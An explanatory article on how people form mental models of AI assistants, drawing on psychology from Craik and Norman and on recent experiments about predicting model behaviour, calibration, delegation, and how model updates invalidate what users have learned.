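# Mental models of AI tools: how users learn to predict a model and what they must relearn when a new one replaces it

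## What a mental model of an AI system is

A mental model of an AI system is a person's working idea of how the system behaves, used to predict what it will do. Anyone who regularly uses a chatbot or a coding assistant forms one. For example, a user may expect the assistant to write decent first drafts but miscount words. Psychologists studied mental models long before AI assistants existed, in people learning to use calculators and text editors. Those tools mostly stayed the same, but developers of AI assistants keep replacing the AI model, the program that produces the answers, so what a person has learned about the old one may be wrong about the new one.

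Suppose a developer builds an application on an AI model and gives the model a search tool, but the model rarely uses it. The developer adds a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application puts before users' messages: "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...". The model starts searching. Later the developer switches to a newer model and keeps the line, and the new model searches for almost everything, including questions it could answer without searching. The example is invented, but the pattern comes from *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to writing prompts for its Claude models. According to the guide, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so wording meant to fix too little tool use may now cause too much. The guide recommends a plain "Use this tool when..." instead.

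The builder had learned something true about the old model. Nothing on the screen showed that it no longer held.

### From Craik to the calculator

The idea that people predict things by simulating them in their heads goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that the mind carries a "small-scale model" of the world and tries out actions on it before taking them. An engineer can predict whether a bridge will bear a train before building it by translating the situation into symbols, working from those symbols to others, and translating the result back into an expectation about the bridge. Craik's favourite comparison was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that added up oscillations of different frequencies to trace the height of the tide. The machine did not need to look like the sea, only to work the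 same way in the respects that mattered. Craik added that any such imitation, being an analogy, must break down somewhere.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird later gave the same name to a theory of how people understand language and reason from it. The theory arose independently, more than 25 years after Craik, as Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024) recount in *Reasoning about possibilities*. It holds that people who hear a description build a mental model of the situation and draw their conclusions from it. Their quick, intuitive models represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false, which leads to confident mistakes. For example, people hear that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching television, or else Mark is at the window looking into the garden. When they then hear that Jane is kneeling by the fire, most conclude that she is watching television. This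 doesn't follow, because the statement about Mark may be the true one, and Jane may then be kneeling by the fire without watching television.

Research on computer use owes more to the American cognitive scientist Donald Norman. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman (1983) watched people think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems on three kinds of hand-held calculator. Their mental models were incomplete. They were also unstable, because people forgot details they had not used for a while. People mixed up the features of similar machines, and they kept up what Norman called superstitions. Only one of the three designs needed to be cleared before each new problem, and two presses of the CLEAR button cleared it fully. People pressed CLEAR several times on all three. One person said that a similar extra press of another key was "just a superstition, but it makes me feel more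 comfortable".

Norman did not think this foolish. One rule that works on every calculator takes a fraction of a second to follow and spares people from remembering what each machine needs. The capitals in the system prompt look like the same kind of rule, but an extra press of CLEAR before a new problem changes nothing, whereas an emphatic instruction changes what a more responsive model does. A superstition about an AI model can therefore be a harmless precaution with one version and cause problems with the next.

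Norman also distinguished the mental model, which is what the user actually has in mind, from the conceptual model, which designers or teachers devise to help people learn the system. Anthropic offers users something like a conceptual model when it advises them to think of Claude as a "brilliant but new employee" who does not know how their office works. Metaphors like this are easy to learn, but they mislead users in predictable ways. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review from the late 1980s for the US National Research Council, gives the example of beginners who thought of a text editor as a typewriter. They learned the letter keys easily but kept making errors with the backspace and return keys, which worked differently in the editor. The comparison with a new employee rightly suggests that users should explain the background to a task. It also suggests that Claude will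 give the same answer when asked the same question twice, which a language model may not do.

### Theory, expectation and habit

A regular user's knowledge of an AI system is usually a mixture of theory, expectation and habit. The user may believe that the system looks up its answers in a database, expect it to get the dates right nine times in ten when it summarises a contract, and open every request with a line in capitals out of habit. The National Research Council review drew a related division for ordinary software, between memorised sequences of commands, general methods for reaching a goal, and knowledge of how the system works, and reserved the term "mental model" for the last of these. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) uses the term more loosely, for a user's understanding of an AI system in general. Research on AI assistants needs the looser sense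 because few users have much of a theory of how the system works.

Only the expectation can be right or wrong about behaviour. If a user expects correct dates nine times in ten, a researcher can run the task a hundred times and count. A theory of the mechanism can't be tested this way until someone derives a prediction from it. A habit need not involve any belief. Norman's subjects, for example, pressed keys that they knew they did not need to press. So a researcher who finds old capitals in a prompt cannot conclude that its author still thinks they are necessary, because the author may have forgotten they are there.

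People can predict a system well from a false theory. Anthropic notes that Claude sometimes starts to wrap up its work as it nears the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A user who believes that the model gets tired would predict this correctly. The same user might also expect a break to help, but it would not, because the window would still hold the same amount of text. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Berry and Broadbent in which people could run a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. The National Research Council review calls the extreme case a "surrogate", an idea that reproduces everything a system does without matching how the system does it. The review expresses doubt that anyone holds a complete surrogate even for a pocket calculator. In one study it describes, students who had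 used calculators for years disagreed about whether the machine works out a sum after a number key, after the plus key or only after the equals key.

A good surrogate is enough for someone who uses one unchanging system. If the developer replaces part of the system, however, the surrogate is less useful because it lists what the old system did without identifying which behaviors depended on that part.

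### Why language models are hard to learn

Today's AI assistants are built on language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) contrast such systems with a calculator. A calculator has a button for each of its fixed functions, so a newcomer can see what it can do. A language model gives the user an empty box that accepts a request in any form and at any level of detail, with nothing to show the limits of what the model can attempt.

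A language model's output also varies, so a single trial shows much less about what it will do next time than a single press of a calculator key does. If a model succeeds at some task in seven attempts out of ten, a user who tries it twice will see two successes about half the time and two failures about one time in eleven. Two colleagues can therefore form opposite beliefs about the same model, each based on their own experience.

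Given an empty input box, people expect a new tool to work like the ones they used before. *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* (Hoefer, 2025) describes 18 people who tried a calendar that turned spoken accounts of their day into entries. The system could follow long, rambling narratives, but one participant, used to Siri cutting in after a pause, felt rushed. Another, who had used Zoom's automatic transcripts, concluded that it was necessary to "speak like a computer". The computer science students were the most cautious, while people with less technical experience talked to the calendar more as they would to a friend. This was a small convenience sample, and the explanations are the participants' own, but the findings agree with what Norman saw in people who carried rules from one calculator to another.

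AI systems also change. Hoefer points out that a developer can replace the language model inside a product and leave users with new "brains" in the same old "skin". A version is one released AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6. A generation is a group of versions that the developer presents as a step up from the last group, as Anthropic does with its Claude 5 models. A product's name may not show the version or the generation, and developers can alter a hosted system without announcing it.

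The model is also only one part of the system a user interacts with. It runs inside a harness, the software that supplies tools, files, memory and standing instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that the prompt, the text the user writes, is a small share of what the model receives. Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, for its newer models. Users who switched to one of these models in Claude Code therefore got new instructions at the same time, and could hardly have told from the answers which change had caused a difference.

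Subramonyam and colleagues use the term "gulf of envisioning" for the distance between a user's first, vague intention and a prompt that foresees what the model can do with it. Older accounts of computer use described a gulf of execution, between what people intend and the actions a system allows, and a gulf of evaluation, between what the system puts out and what people can make of it. Plain language narrows the gulf of execution because users can simply state their goal, but they now face the difficulty of envisioning before they type anything.

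A user's mental model of an AI system has three parts. The first is knowing what to ask for, which means working out what the task involves and what the model could contribute. Subramonyam and colleagues call a failure here the capability gap. For example, a user who wants a retirement toast and types only "Write a toast for Taylor" leaves out the party, the length and the golf jokes. The second part is knowing how to phrase the request, and the instruction gap occurs when the model interprets the words differently than the user meant them. In a programming example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude whether it can "suggest some changes", and Claude sometimes only suggests them, though the user wanted them made. The third part is having some idea of what the output should look like, and the intentionality gap is the lack of one. A user who has never considered what a good toast for Taylor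 would contain has nothing to compare the draft with, and may settle for polishing the first one.

The argument draws on the psychology of writing and problem solving and on an analysis of three existing interfaces. It includes no measurements of how wide the gaps are or how fast practice closes them. Still, it gives reason to expect that a better model will narrow some gaps more than others. A new version may narrow the instruction gap by interpreting carelessly worded requests more charitably, but it cannot supply a goal that the user has not yet formed.

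### Where an expectation acts

A user's expectations of a model affect how they word requests, which tasks they hand over, and what they check. A builder who thinks a model underuses its search tool puts the instruction to search in capitals. The same belief may lead the builder to avoid asking the model about recent events, or to look up every date it gives.

Delegation means handing over a task and deciding how closely to check the result. Whether it goes well depends largely on calibration, the match between how often a person expects the system to succeed and how often it does. Someone who expects nine successes in ten and gets six is overconfident. A user can also be calibrated on average but wrong about particular kinds of task. For example, a user might expect 75% success on everything when the model succeeds on 95% of letters and 55% of tax questions. If half the requests are of each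 kind, the user's overall expectation is exactly right, but they check the letters too much and the tax answers too little.

Mistakes in some of the three places are easier to notice than in others. If the wording is wrong, the user often sees it in the output, as the builder saw the needless searches. An expectation that is too low can survive for years, because a user who never hands over a task never sees the model succeed at it. Hoefer cites research by Moran on people who decided early that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa could do little, and who did not test the limits again after the assistants had improved. An expectation that is too high is dangerous because the user stops checking the output and misses the errors that would have corrected the belief.

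### How researchers measure expectations

Researchers cannot observe people's expectations directly, so they study them in several ways. One is to ask people to predict what a system will do and compare the predictions with its behaviour. Hoffman and colleagues call this a quick window into a mental model and advise also asking for reasons and a confidence rating. But the result depends on which cases the researcher picks, and people at work may never stop to make such predictions. Watching whether someone accepts an answer or checks it is closer to practice, but people also check answers they expect to be right when a mistake would have serious consequences. Logs record behaviour without interrupting it. Villareale and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*, recorded a session of a game in which players try to make a smart speaker say a given word.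 The players began with questions that made sense to them and later packed their questions with keywords, as if for a web search. The log shows this change, but a researcher has to infer the belief behind it, and requests that people thought not worth making are never logged. Researchers can learn about those requests, and people's reasons, through interviews, but people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and Villareale and Zhu note that much of a mental model is unconscious. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method because the methods don't always agree. They cite work by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour any better.

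## Experiments on how people form expectations of a model

In a laboratory experiment, a researcher can control what people have seen or heard about a model before asking them to predict what it will do. But the tasks are artificial, and most published experiments used models that are now several generations old.

### From one answer to the next

People use a model's answer to one question to infer how it will do on others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule behind these inferences the human generalization function. For example, someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem will probably trust it with primary school arithmetic but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

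Write f for the model, x for a question, and b(x | f) for the probability that a person gives to f answering x correctly. The person then sees how f answers a different question, x′, and revises the probability to b(x | x′, f). The human generalization function is this revised belief, for every pair of questions. The change in belief is the difference between the two:

Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

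If the physics answer raises someone's belief about an arithmetic question from 0.70 to 0.85, Δ is 0.15. If it doesn't change their belief about a Japanese novel, Δ is zero.

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to measure how seeing one of a language model's answers changes what people expect of it. Respondents estimated how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and then gave a new estimate. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. The survey named no particular model, so the estimates reflect how people reason from an example rather than what they have heard about, say, GPT-4. In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, on the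 answers collected so far and used it to pick pairs more likely to change estimates. They collected 18,972 examples. Because they selected pairs this way, we can't use the data to estimate how often an ordinary answer changes a user's mind.

The changes were fairly predictable, so people evidently share some sense of which questions are related. The researchers tested several predictors on 492 new pairs of questions and scored them by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a pair that changed people's beliefs above one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. A predictor that used only whether the model had answered the earlier question correctly scored 0.60, and one that also used whether the two questions came from the same task scored 0.69. BERT, which used the text of the questions, scored 0.81.

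People also seem to learn more from a model's failures than from its successes. BERT predicted a 46% chance of a changed belief after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would change people's belief that the model can do difficult chemistry, but a right answer would hardly affect it.

### How a better model can do worse

Developers usually test models on a fixed set of questions. In practice people choose what to ask, and their choice depends on what they believe about the model. Let h(x | f) be the share of the questions handed to model f that are question x, and let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The success rate in use is then

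Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

A better model raises t, but it may also change h. So a new model can answer everything the old one could, and more, and still have a lower success rate in use. Vafa and colleagues prove that for any two such models, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong, some pattern of human choices produces this reversal. The proof doesn't show whether people actually choose that way.

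To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose a user has 100 questions in arithmetic, 100 in single-variable calculus and 100 in multivariable calculus. The old model can only do arithmetic. The user learns this, gives it only the arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers. The new model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. The user sees it solve some multivariable problems, assumes it can also do single-variable ones, and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong, so the success rate falls from 100% to 67%.

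Whether the user is worse off with the new model depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses one point, the user scores 100 with either model. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the user still scores 100 with the old model but loses 700 with the new one. When a wrong answer loses α points, a sensible user would delegate only if the chance of success is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 90% when α is 9. But a user who is 95% sure that a model capable of multivariable calculus can do the single-variable kind would delegate in both cases, so this caution doesn't help if the model can't.

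To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared BERT's predictions of what people would believe with the actual answers of eight models. Their measure rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and α sets how much the wrong ones count. With the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the much weaker Alpaca lowest, at 0.466. With a 99% threshold, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, at 0.392 to 0.379. A plausible reason is that a strong model makes fewer of the mistakes that people learn most from.

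However, the reversal is small and depends on simulated beliefs. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the scores imply that simulated users gave both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, with GPT-4 slightly higher than Alpaca. A user who required 99% certainty would not delegate at 60%. The survey is good evidence that people generalize in shared and predictable ways, but much weaker evidence that better models leave careful users worse off.

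### One ability or several

A survey respondent sees one answer, but a regular user sees hundreds and might learn what a model is good and bad at. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, tested this with trivia. In January 2023, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 questions, each set on one topic (art history, video games, cities or mathematics). After every set they guessed their own score and that of a teammate. Half had a teammate described as an "AI system" and half had another person. Two thirds then saw the true scores.

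The AI systems were language models of the time, chosen so that their accuracy on each topic was close to that of real people who had taken the same quiz. Any difference in how participants judged the AI systems and other people was therefore probably due to the label. Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat it by only 0.8.

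Kelly and colleagues analysed the guesses with item response theory, which educational testers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a test. In its simplest form, a score depends on ability minus difficulty, a − d. Here, a was the ability a participant credited to the teammate, and d was how hard the participant thought the questions were for it. Using a separate value of a for each of the four topics predicted the guesses better than using one value for all of them, so people did notice an AI system's strengths and weaknesses.

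But participants expected an AI teammate's abilities in different topics to rise and fall together. They perceived much higher correlations between topics for AI teammates than for human ones, although the true correlations were similar. The effect was clearest among participants with a weak AI teammate. After the first round of feedback, these participants lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, even for mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low. After four rounds, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average.

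Users who think like this can be well calibrated on average and still choose the wrong answers to check. The experiment covered one kind of task and early systems, and the participants were online workers with no particular knowledge of AI. But it does show that people can see the relevant scores for each topic and still not distinguish enough between the topics.

### Predicting what a model will choose

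Trivia questions have right answers, but reasonable people differ on how to divide a budget or how much risk to take. A user who leaves such decisions to a model also needs to know what it will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 people in the United States to make nine decisions about money, including bets, a choice between earlier and later payments, gifts to a stranger and two strategic games. Participants then predicted the average choice that an AI chatbot made in the same situations on behalf of a human user. They could read the chatbot's instructions, and they earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the correct value. The chatbot was GPT-4o, though participants didn't know this.

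To summarise the results, the researchers used a measure called relative prediction accuracy, or RPA. For each decision, let X be the average choice people made for themselves, Y the model's average choice and P the average prediction. Then

RPA = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

RPA is 1 when people predict the model perfectly, 0 when they predict what people themselves chose, and 0.5 when the prediction is equally far from both. In one decision, about how much of 100 tokens to give away, people gave 27.27 on average and GPT-4o gave 48.94. On average, people predicted that GPT-4o would give 31.68. That prediction was 17.26 tokens from the model's choice and 4.41 from the human average, so the RPA is 1 − 17.26/(17.26 + 4.41), or about 0.20.

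| Decision | People's own choice | Prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice | RPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens (35% chance to triple the stake) | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.154 |
| Bet from 200 tokens (50% chance of 2.5 times the stake) | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.161 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.145 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.204 |
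| Gift from 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.161 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled for the recipient | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.105 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, halved for the recipient | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.170 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.130 |
| Guess at two thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.078 |

Every value is between 0.08 and 0.20, so the predictions were always much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. If anything, the measure slightly overstates accuracy, because the formula uses only distances and ignores direction. In the first bet, GPT-4o staked far less than people did, but participants predicted that it would stake more, and the RPA was still 0.154.

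He and colleagues call this error anthropomorphic projection. They also found another error, self-projection, in which people who gave away more themselves expected the AI to give away more. For the simple gift from 100 tokens, every extra 10 tokens a person gave went with about 3.5 extra tokens in their prediction. To check whether participants were just repeating their earlier answers from memory, the researchers also asked for predictions about a gift from 200 tokens, which participants had never decided for themselves. Participants' other gifts still predicted what they expected of the AI, while their bets were much weaker predictors.

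This seems to conflict with the trivia experiment, in which people's opinion of their own ability explained little of what they expected of an AI teammate. Perhaps people assume that an AI system knows more than they do but would make the choices they would make. In a follow-up in September 2025, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead of an AI's. They projected their own choices onto other people slightly more, on average, than the first group had projected theirs onto the AI. Yet their predictions were much more accurate than the first group's poor predictions of GPT-4o, because other people's average choices were similar to their own group's.

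Frequent users of generative AI did not clearly differ from others in how much they projected or how well they predicted. That may be because ordinary use, such as asking for a recipe or a cover letter, gives people little practice at predicting how a chatbot would gamble on their behalf.

He and colleagues also analyze how people with these beliefs delegate, and find another case in which a better model leaves the user worse off. Suppose a user's standard choice is typically 10 units away from the best one, and the user perceives only half of any model's bias. A model that is always 21 units off seems to be 10.5 units off, so the user sticks with the standard choice. An improved model that is 19 units off seems to be only 9.5 units off. The user now delegates whenever working out the best choice would take too much effort, and the error in those cases rises from about 10 units to 19. A user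 with correct beliefs would have used neither model.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Newer models may choose more as people do, or as people expect. Self-projection, the tendency to expect a model to choose as you would, is likely to last longer, as the researchers argue. If a generous person and a stingy one each expect the same answer to resemble their own choice, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the model does.

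### What users hear before they start

People usually hear about a model before they try it, from a launch announcement, a leaderboard or a colleague. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) varied what people read about a model independently of which model they used. Their 162 participants each used one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4. Beforehand, they read a page introducing a model from the same family, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them read about the model they were going to use, a third (the oversold group) read about a stronger one, and a third (the undersold group) read about a weaker one.

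Participants then spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks. They tried to reproduce a picture, wrote to a "Dr. Rogers" about a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of letters such as YOLD. Before and after the session they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale and its intelligence on a seven-point scale.

At the start, the oversold group gave average ratings of 4.21 for usefulness and 5.46 for intelligence, while the undersold group gave 3.96 and 4.79. After the three tasks, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The less accurate the description was, the more people revised their ratings. Even those given an accurate description ended up slightly less impressed than they began.

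The evidence that a gap remained is weaker than the evidence that it narrowed, because Morabito and colleagues tested the initial difference and the size of the revisions but not the final difference. They are also inconsistent about when participants gave their first ratings. Their description of the procedure puts these ratings before the introductory page, but their analysis treats them as a reaction to it. If that description is right, the page can't have caused the initial gap.

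The groups also used different models. Nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst, so participants whose model was oversold had weaker models on average. This makes any remaining gap more striking, because the group with the weaker models gave the higher ratings. The difference in models also explains some of the narrowing, but the size of the misdescription was still linked to the size of the revision after the researchers controlled for the model participants actually used.

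The description had no clear effect on the quality of the work. GPT-5 scored what participants handed in, and each step up in the true model raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the description raised it by 0.14, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The picture task showed no difference between models because the same image generator drew every picture. Both GPT-5 and people are rough judges of how funny an acronym is. GPT-5's scores agreed with those of human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, with correlations of about 0.3.

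On the acronym task, the oversold group sent more messages than the undersold group, but shorter ones, often little more than a demand to try again. The phrases they handed in were closer to the model's wording, while the undersold group built more on the model's suggestions. Since the oversold participants tended to have weaker models, some of these differences may be prompt adaptation, meaning that people were responding to how the model behaved rather than to the page's description of it.

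How people revised their opinion of the model was predicted by whether they felt it had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident about doing the tasks with it, but not by the quality of the work. Participants had to judge that quality themselves and may have judged it badly. Still, the result suggests that a user can work with a model for a while and form a firm opinion of it, yet learn little about how good its answers are. Morabito and colleagues point out that public leaderboards built on users' votes may have the same weakness, even if voters' standards do not rise over time.

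People who used chatbots often, or felt comfortable with them, were no less affected by the description. But with only nine people for each combination of true and described model, the study was too small to rule out a modest effect of familiarity. The questions about familiarity were also about chatbots in general, so it is unclear whether someone who had used GPT-3.5 every day for a year would have believed a page that called it GPT-5. The differences were largest in the acronym task, which always came last, so the effect may be stronger in open-ended tasks, or it may grow as people keep working. The study took place in a single session, so it doesn't show whether the gap would disappear after a few weeks.

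### Easy questions that leading models still fail

In the early experiments, people made reasonable inferences about models that had strange gaps in their abilities. Llama 2, one of the models that Vafa and colleagues tested, could work out a figure in economics but failed at a line of basic arithmetic. It kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but lost track in an almost identical one. Current models are far better, which raises the question of whether people can now safely infer that a model that solved a hard problem can solve an easy one.

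*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. For one question, models had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. For another, they had to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations that have different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

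On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers also measured how often a model succeeded consistently across repeated tries and the variations within a family. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Weaker models did much worse, and one scored below 20%.

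Part of the drop would occur even if the variations didn't confuse the model. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly has only about an 89% chance of answering four in a row correctly, if its errors are independent. The lower figure still matters to a user who has seen one success and is about to hand over a hundred similar tasks.

The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. The leading models' failure rates on everyday easy questions are therefore presumably lower.

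Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) is a harder visual test, with tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1% on it, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Newer versions have since replaced both models, but Claude Fable 5 was among the strongest available when it was tested, and its record on coding and reasoning would not have led a user to expect such a low score. The models also tended to succeed on different questions, so knowing what one could see didn't help much in predicting what another could see.

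On text questions, models have largely caught up with people. SimpleBench, a collection of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, used to be advertised as a test on which ordinary people beat every model. Nine people had averaged 83.7% on it. The claim is now crossed out on the SimpleBench website.

When a model succeeds at a hard task, users can now fairly safely assume it will succeed at an easier one, if the easier task is a single question in text. The assumption is poor when the easier task involves looking closely at a picture, because users can learn little from a difficult proof about whether the model can count mugs. It never justifies leaving a large batch of work unchecked, since a model that is right 97% of the time will make about 30 mistakes in 1,000 tasks.

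The opposite inference can be just as misleading. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, failure on an easy question lowered people's expectations for hard ones. That makes sense for a student, since someone who can't do fractions probably can't do calculus, but a model that miscounts coffee mugs may still write excellent software. In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, cited by He and colleagues, people made the same assumption that what is hard for people must be hard for a language model.

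### What feedback can and cannot correct

Better information can improve people's predictions. In the trivia experiment, participants who saw the true scores quickly moved their estimates towards them, mostly within the first four to six sets of questions. Participants with a strong AI teammate soon had different expectations of it from those with a weak one, although the only information they had was a score after each set.

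After that they learned more slowly, and some errors remained. At the end of the experiment, participants still rated a strong AI teammate about 0.6 points higher than an equally strong human one. For weak teammates the difference was about 0.2 points. Participants' estimates for the separate topics had not reached the true values either, even though every score they saw belonged to a single topic. Feedback also did little to correct how they rated themselves. People with weak teammates continued to predict similar scores for themselves and the teammate, although they were doing about three points better.

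Scores may be the wrong kind of information for teaching people where a system is weak. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which counterfactual examples helped people predict an AI system's individual decisions. These examples show how a change in the input would change the system's answer. They also suggest giving people a short introduction to a system's strengths and weaknesses before they start using it, but their experiment did not test one.

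## Experiments that change the model people work with

People who work with an AI system learn where they can trust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied what happens to that knowledge when a developer replaces the system with a more accurate one. In their example, a doctor uses a program that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will soon be readmitted to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now accept bad advice that the old version would not have given.

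### The user's map and the new version's errors

Bansal and colleagues treat the doctor's mental model as a sorting of cases into kinds that are safe to leave to the system and kinds that are not. An update is compatible with this mental model if the new version is right wherever the doctor trusted the old one and the old one was right. New errors in other cases do no harm, because the doctor was not accepting the system's answers there.

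A developer with thousands of users can't know all their maps, so the researchers also define a score that depends only on the two versions. Let a₁(x) be 1 if the old version is right on case x and 0 if it is wrong, and let a₂(x) be the same for the new version. Backward compatibility is then the share of the old version's successes that the new version repeats:

C = Σ a₁(x) · a₂(x) / Σ a₁(x)

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the user knows which 80. The user accepts those answers and does the other 20 cases correctly by hand, so all 100 come out right. The new version is right on 90 cases but fails 8 of the 80 that the old one got right, so its backward compatibility is 72/80, or 90%. If the user keeps accepting answers on the same 80 cases and doing the other 20 by hand, the total falls from 100 correct to 92. The user also doesn't learn that the new version could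 do 18 of those 20 cases, because they never try it on them.

This is quite an ordinary update. The new version is right on 72 of the 80 cases the old version got right and 18 of the 20 it got wrong. Both rates are 90%, as we would expect if the two versions' errors were unrelated.

As with the calculus questions earlier, the harm depends on the penalty for a mistake. In an experiment described below, Bansal and colleagues paid people 4 cents for accepting a right answer, took away 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and paid nothing for a case done by hand. The same payments give these results for the 100 cases:

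| Version and user | Correct cases | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, accurate map | 100 | $3.20 |
| New version, old map | 92 | $1.60 |
| New version, user accepts every answer | 90 | $2.00 |
| New version, accurate new map | 100 | $3.60 |

A user with an outdated mental model of the system gets more cases right than someone who accepts all of its answers, but earns less. The user earns half as much as before, even though the new system is better and a user who relearned it would earn more than before.

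### A game with an assistant called Marvin

To see whether real people lose out in this way, Bansal and colleagues built a web game in which players decide whether boxes are defective. An AI assistant called Marvin suggests an answer. Players can accept it, or press "compute" to get the right answer but earn nothing. The researchers set the right answers at random, so players couldn't get better at judging boxes. The only thing they could learn was when Marvin made mistakes, for example on boxes that were both blue and square. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. With the payments above, players who always accepted or always computed would earn nothing on average, so they had to learn the pattern to make money.

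Each player, recruited from an online marketplace for small jobs, saw 150 boxes. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, Marvin kept making errors on the same kinds of box. For others, it made errors on only a subset of those boxes, such as small blue squares rather than blue squares of any size, so what players had learned about its errors was too cautious but still safe. A third group got an incompatible update, which led Marvin to make mistakes on boxes it used to judge correctly.

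Compatible updates raised the players' scores. The incompatible update lowered them, and those players did worse than if Marvin had stayed at 80%. They then learned the new pattern, and their scores settled again. A harder pattern can't explain the difference between the two kinds of update, because both raised the number of features that defined Marvin's errors from two to three.

The game did make it easy for an update to do harm. A player with a perfect mental model of Marvin would earn an average of 3.2 cents per box before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 boxes, the update would add only 15 cents, and a single extra mistake would wipe that out. But the game also made relearning easier, because players saw their result after every box and Marvin's errors followed a simple rule. Someone who uses a language model to summarise reports may not hear about an error for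 weeks, if ever, and would probably take much longer to correct their mental model.

### Training a new version to keep old successes

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), a fuller account of the same work, also reports that ordinary training does little to prevent new errors. The researchers trained pairs of simple prediction programs to forecast reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The old version in each pair learned from 200 examples and the new one from 5,000. The new version was better at telling the two outcomes apart in all six comparisons, but backward compatibility, the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also got right, was only between 40% and 76%. These figures may be worse than usual, because few real updates start from a version trained on so little.

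The researchers' remedy is to make new errors more expensive during training. Training normally reduces a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the program's predictions are. They add a penalty D, which equals the loss on cases the old version got right and zero on all others:

L_c = L + λ · D

If λ is 1, an error on a case the old version got right counts double. Raising λ improves compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy and later with more. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's predictions, but this worked less well, partly because the new version also learned the old one's mistakes.

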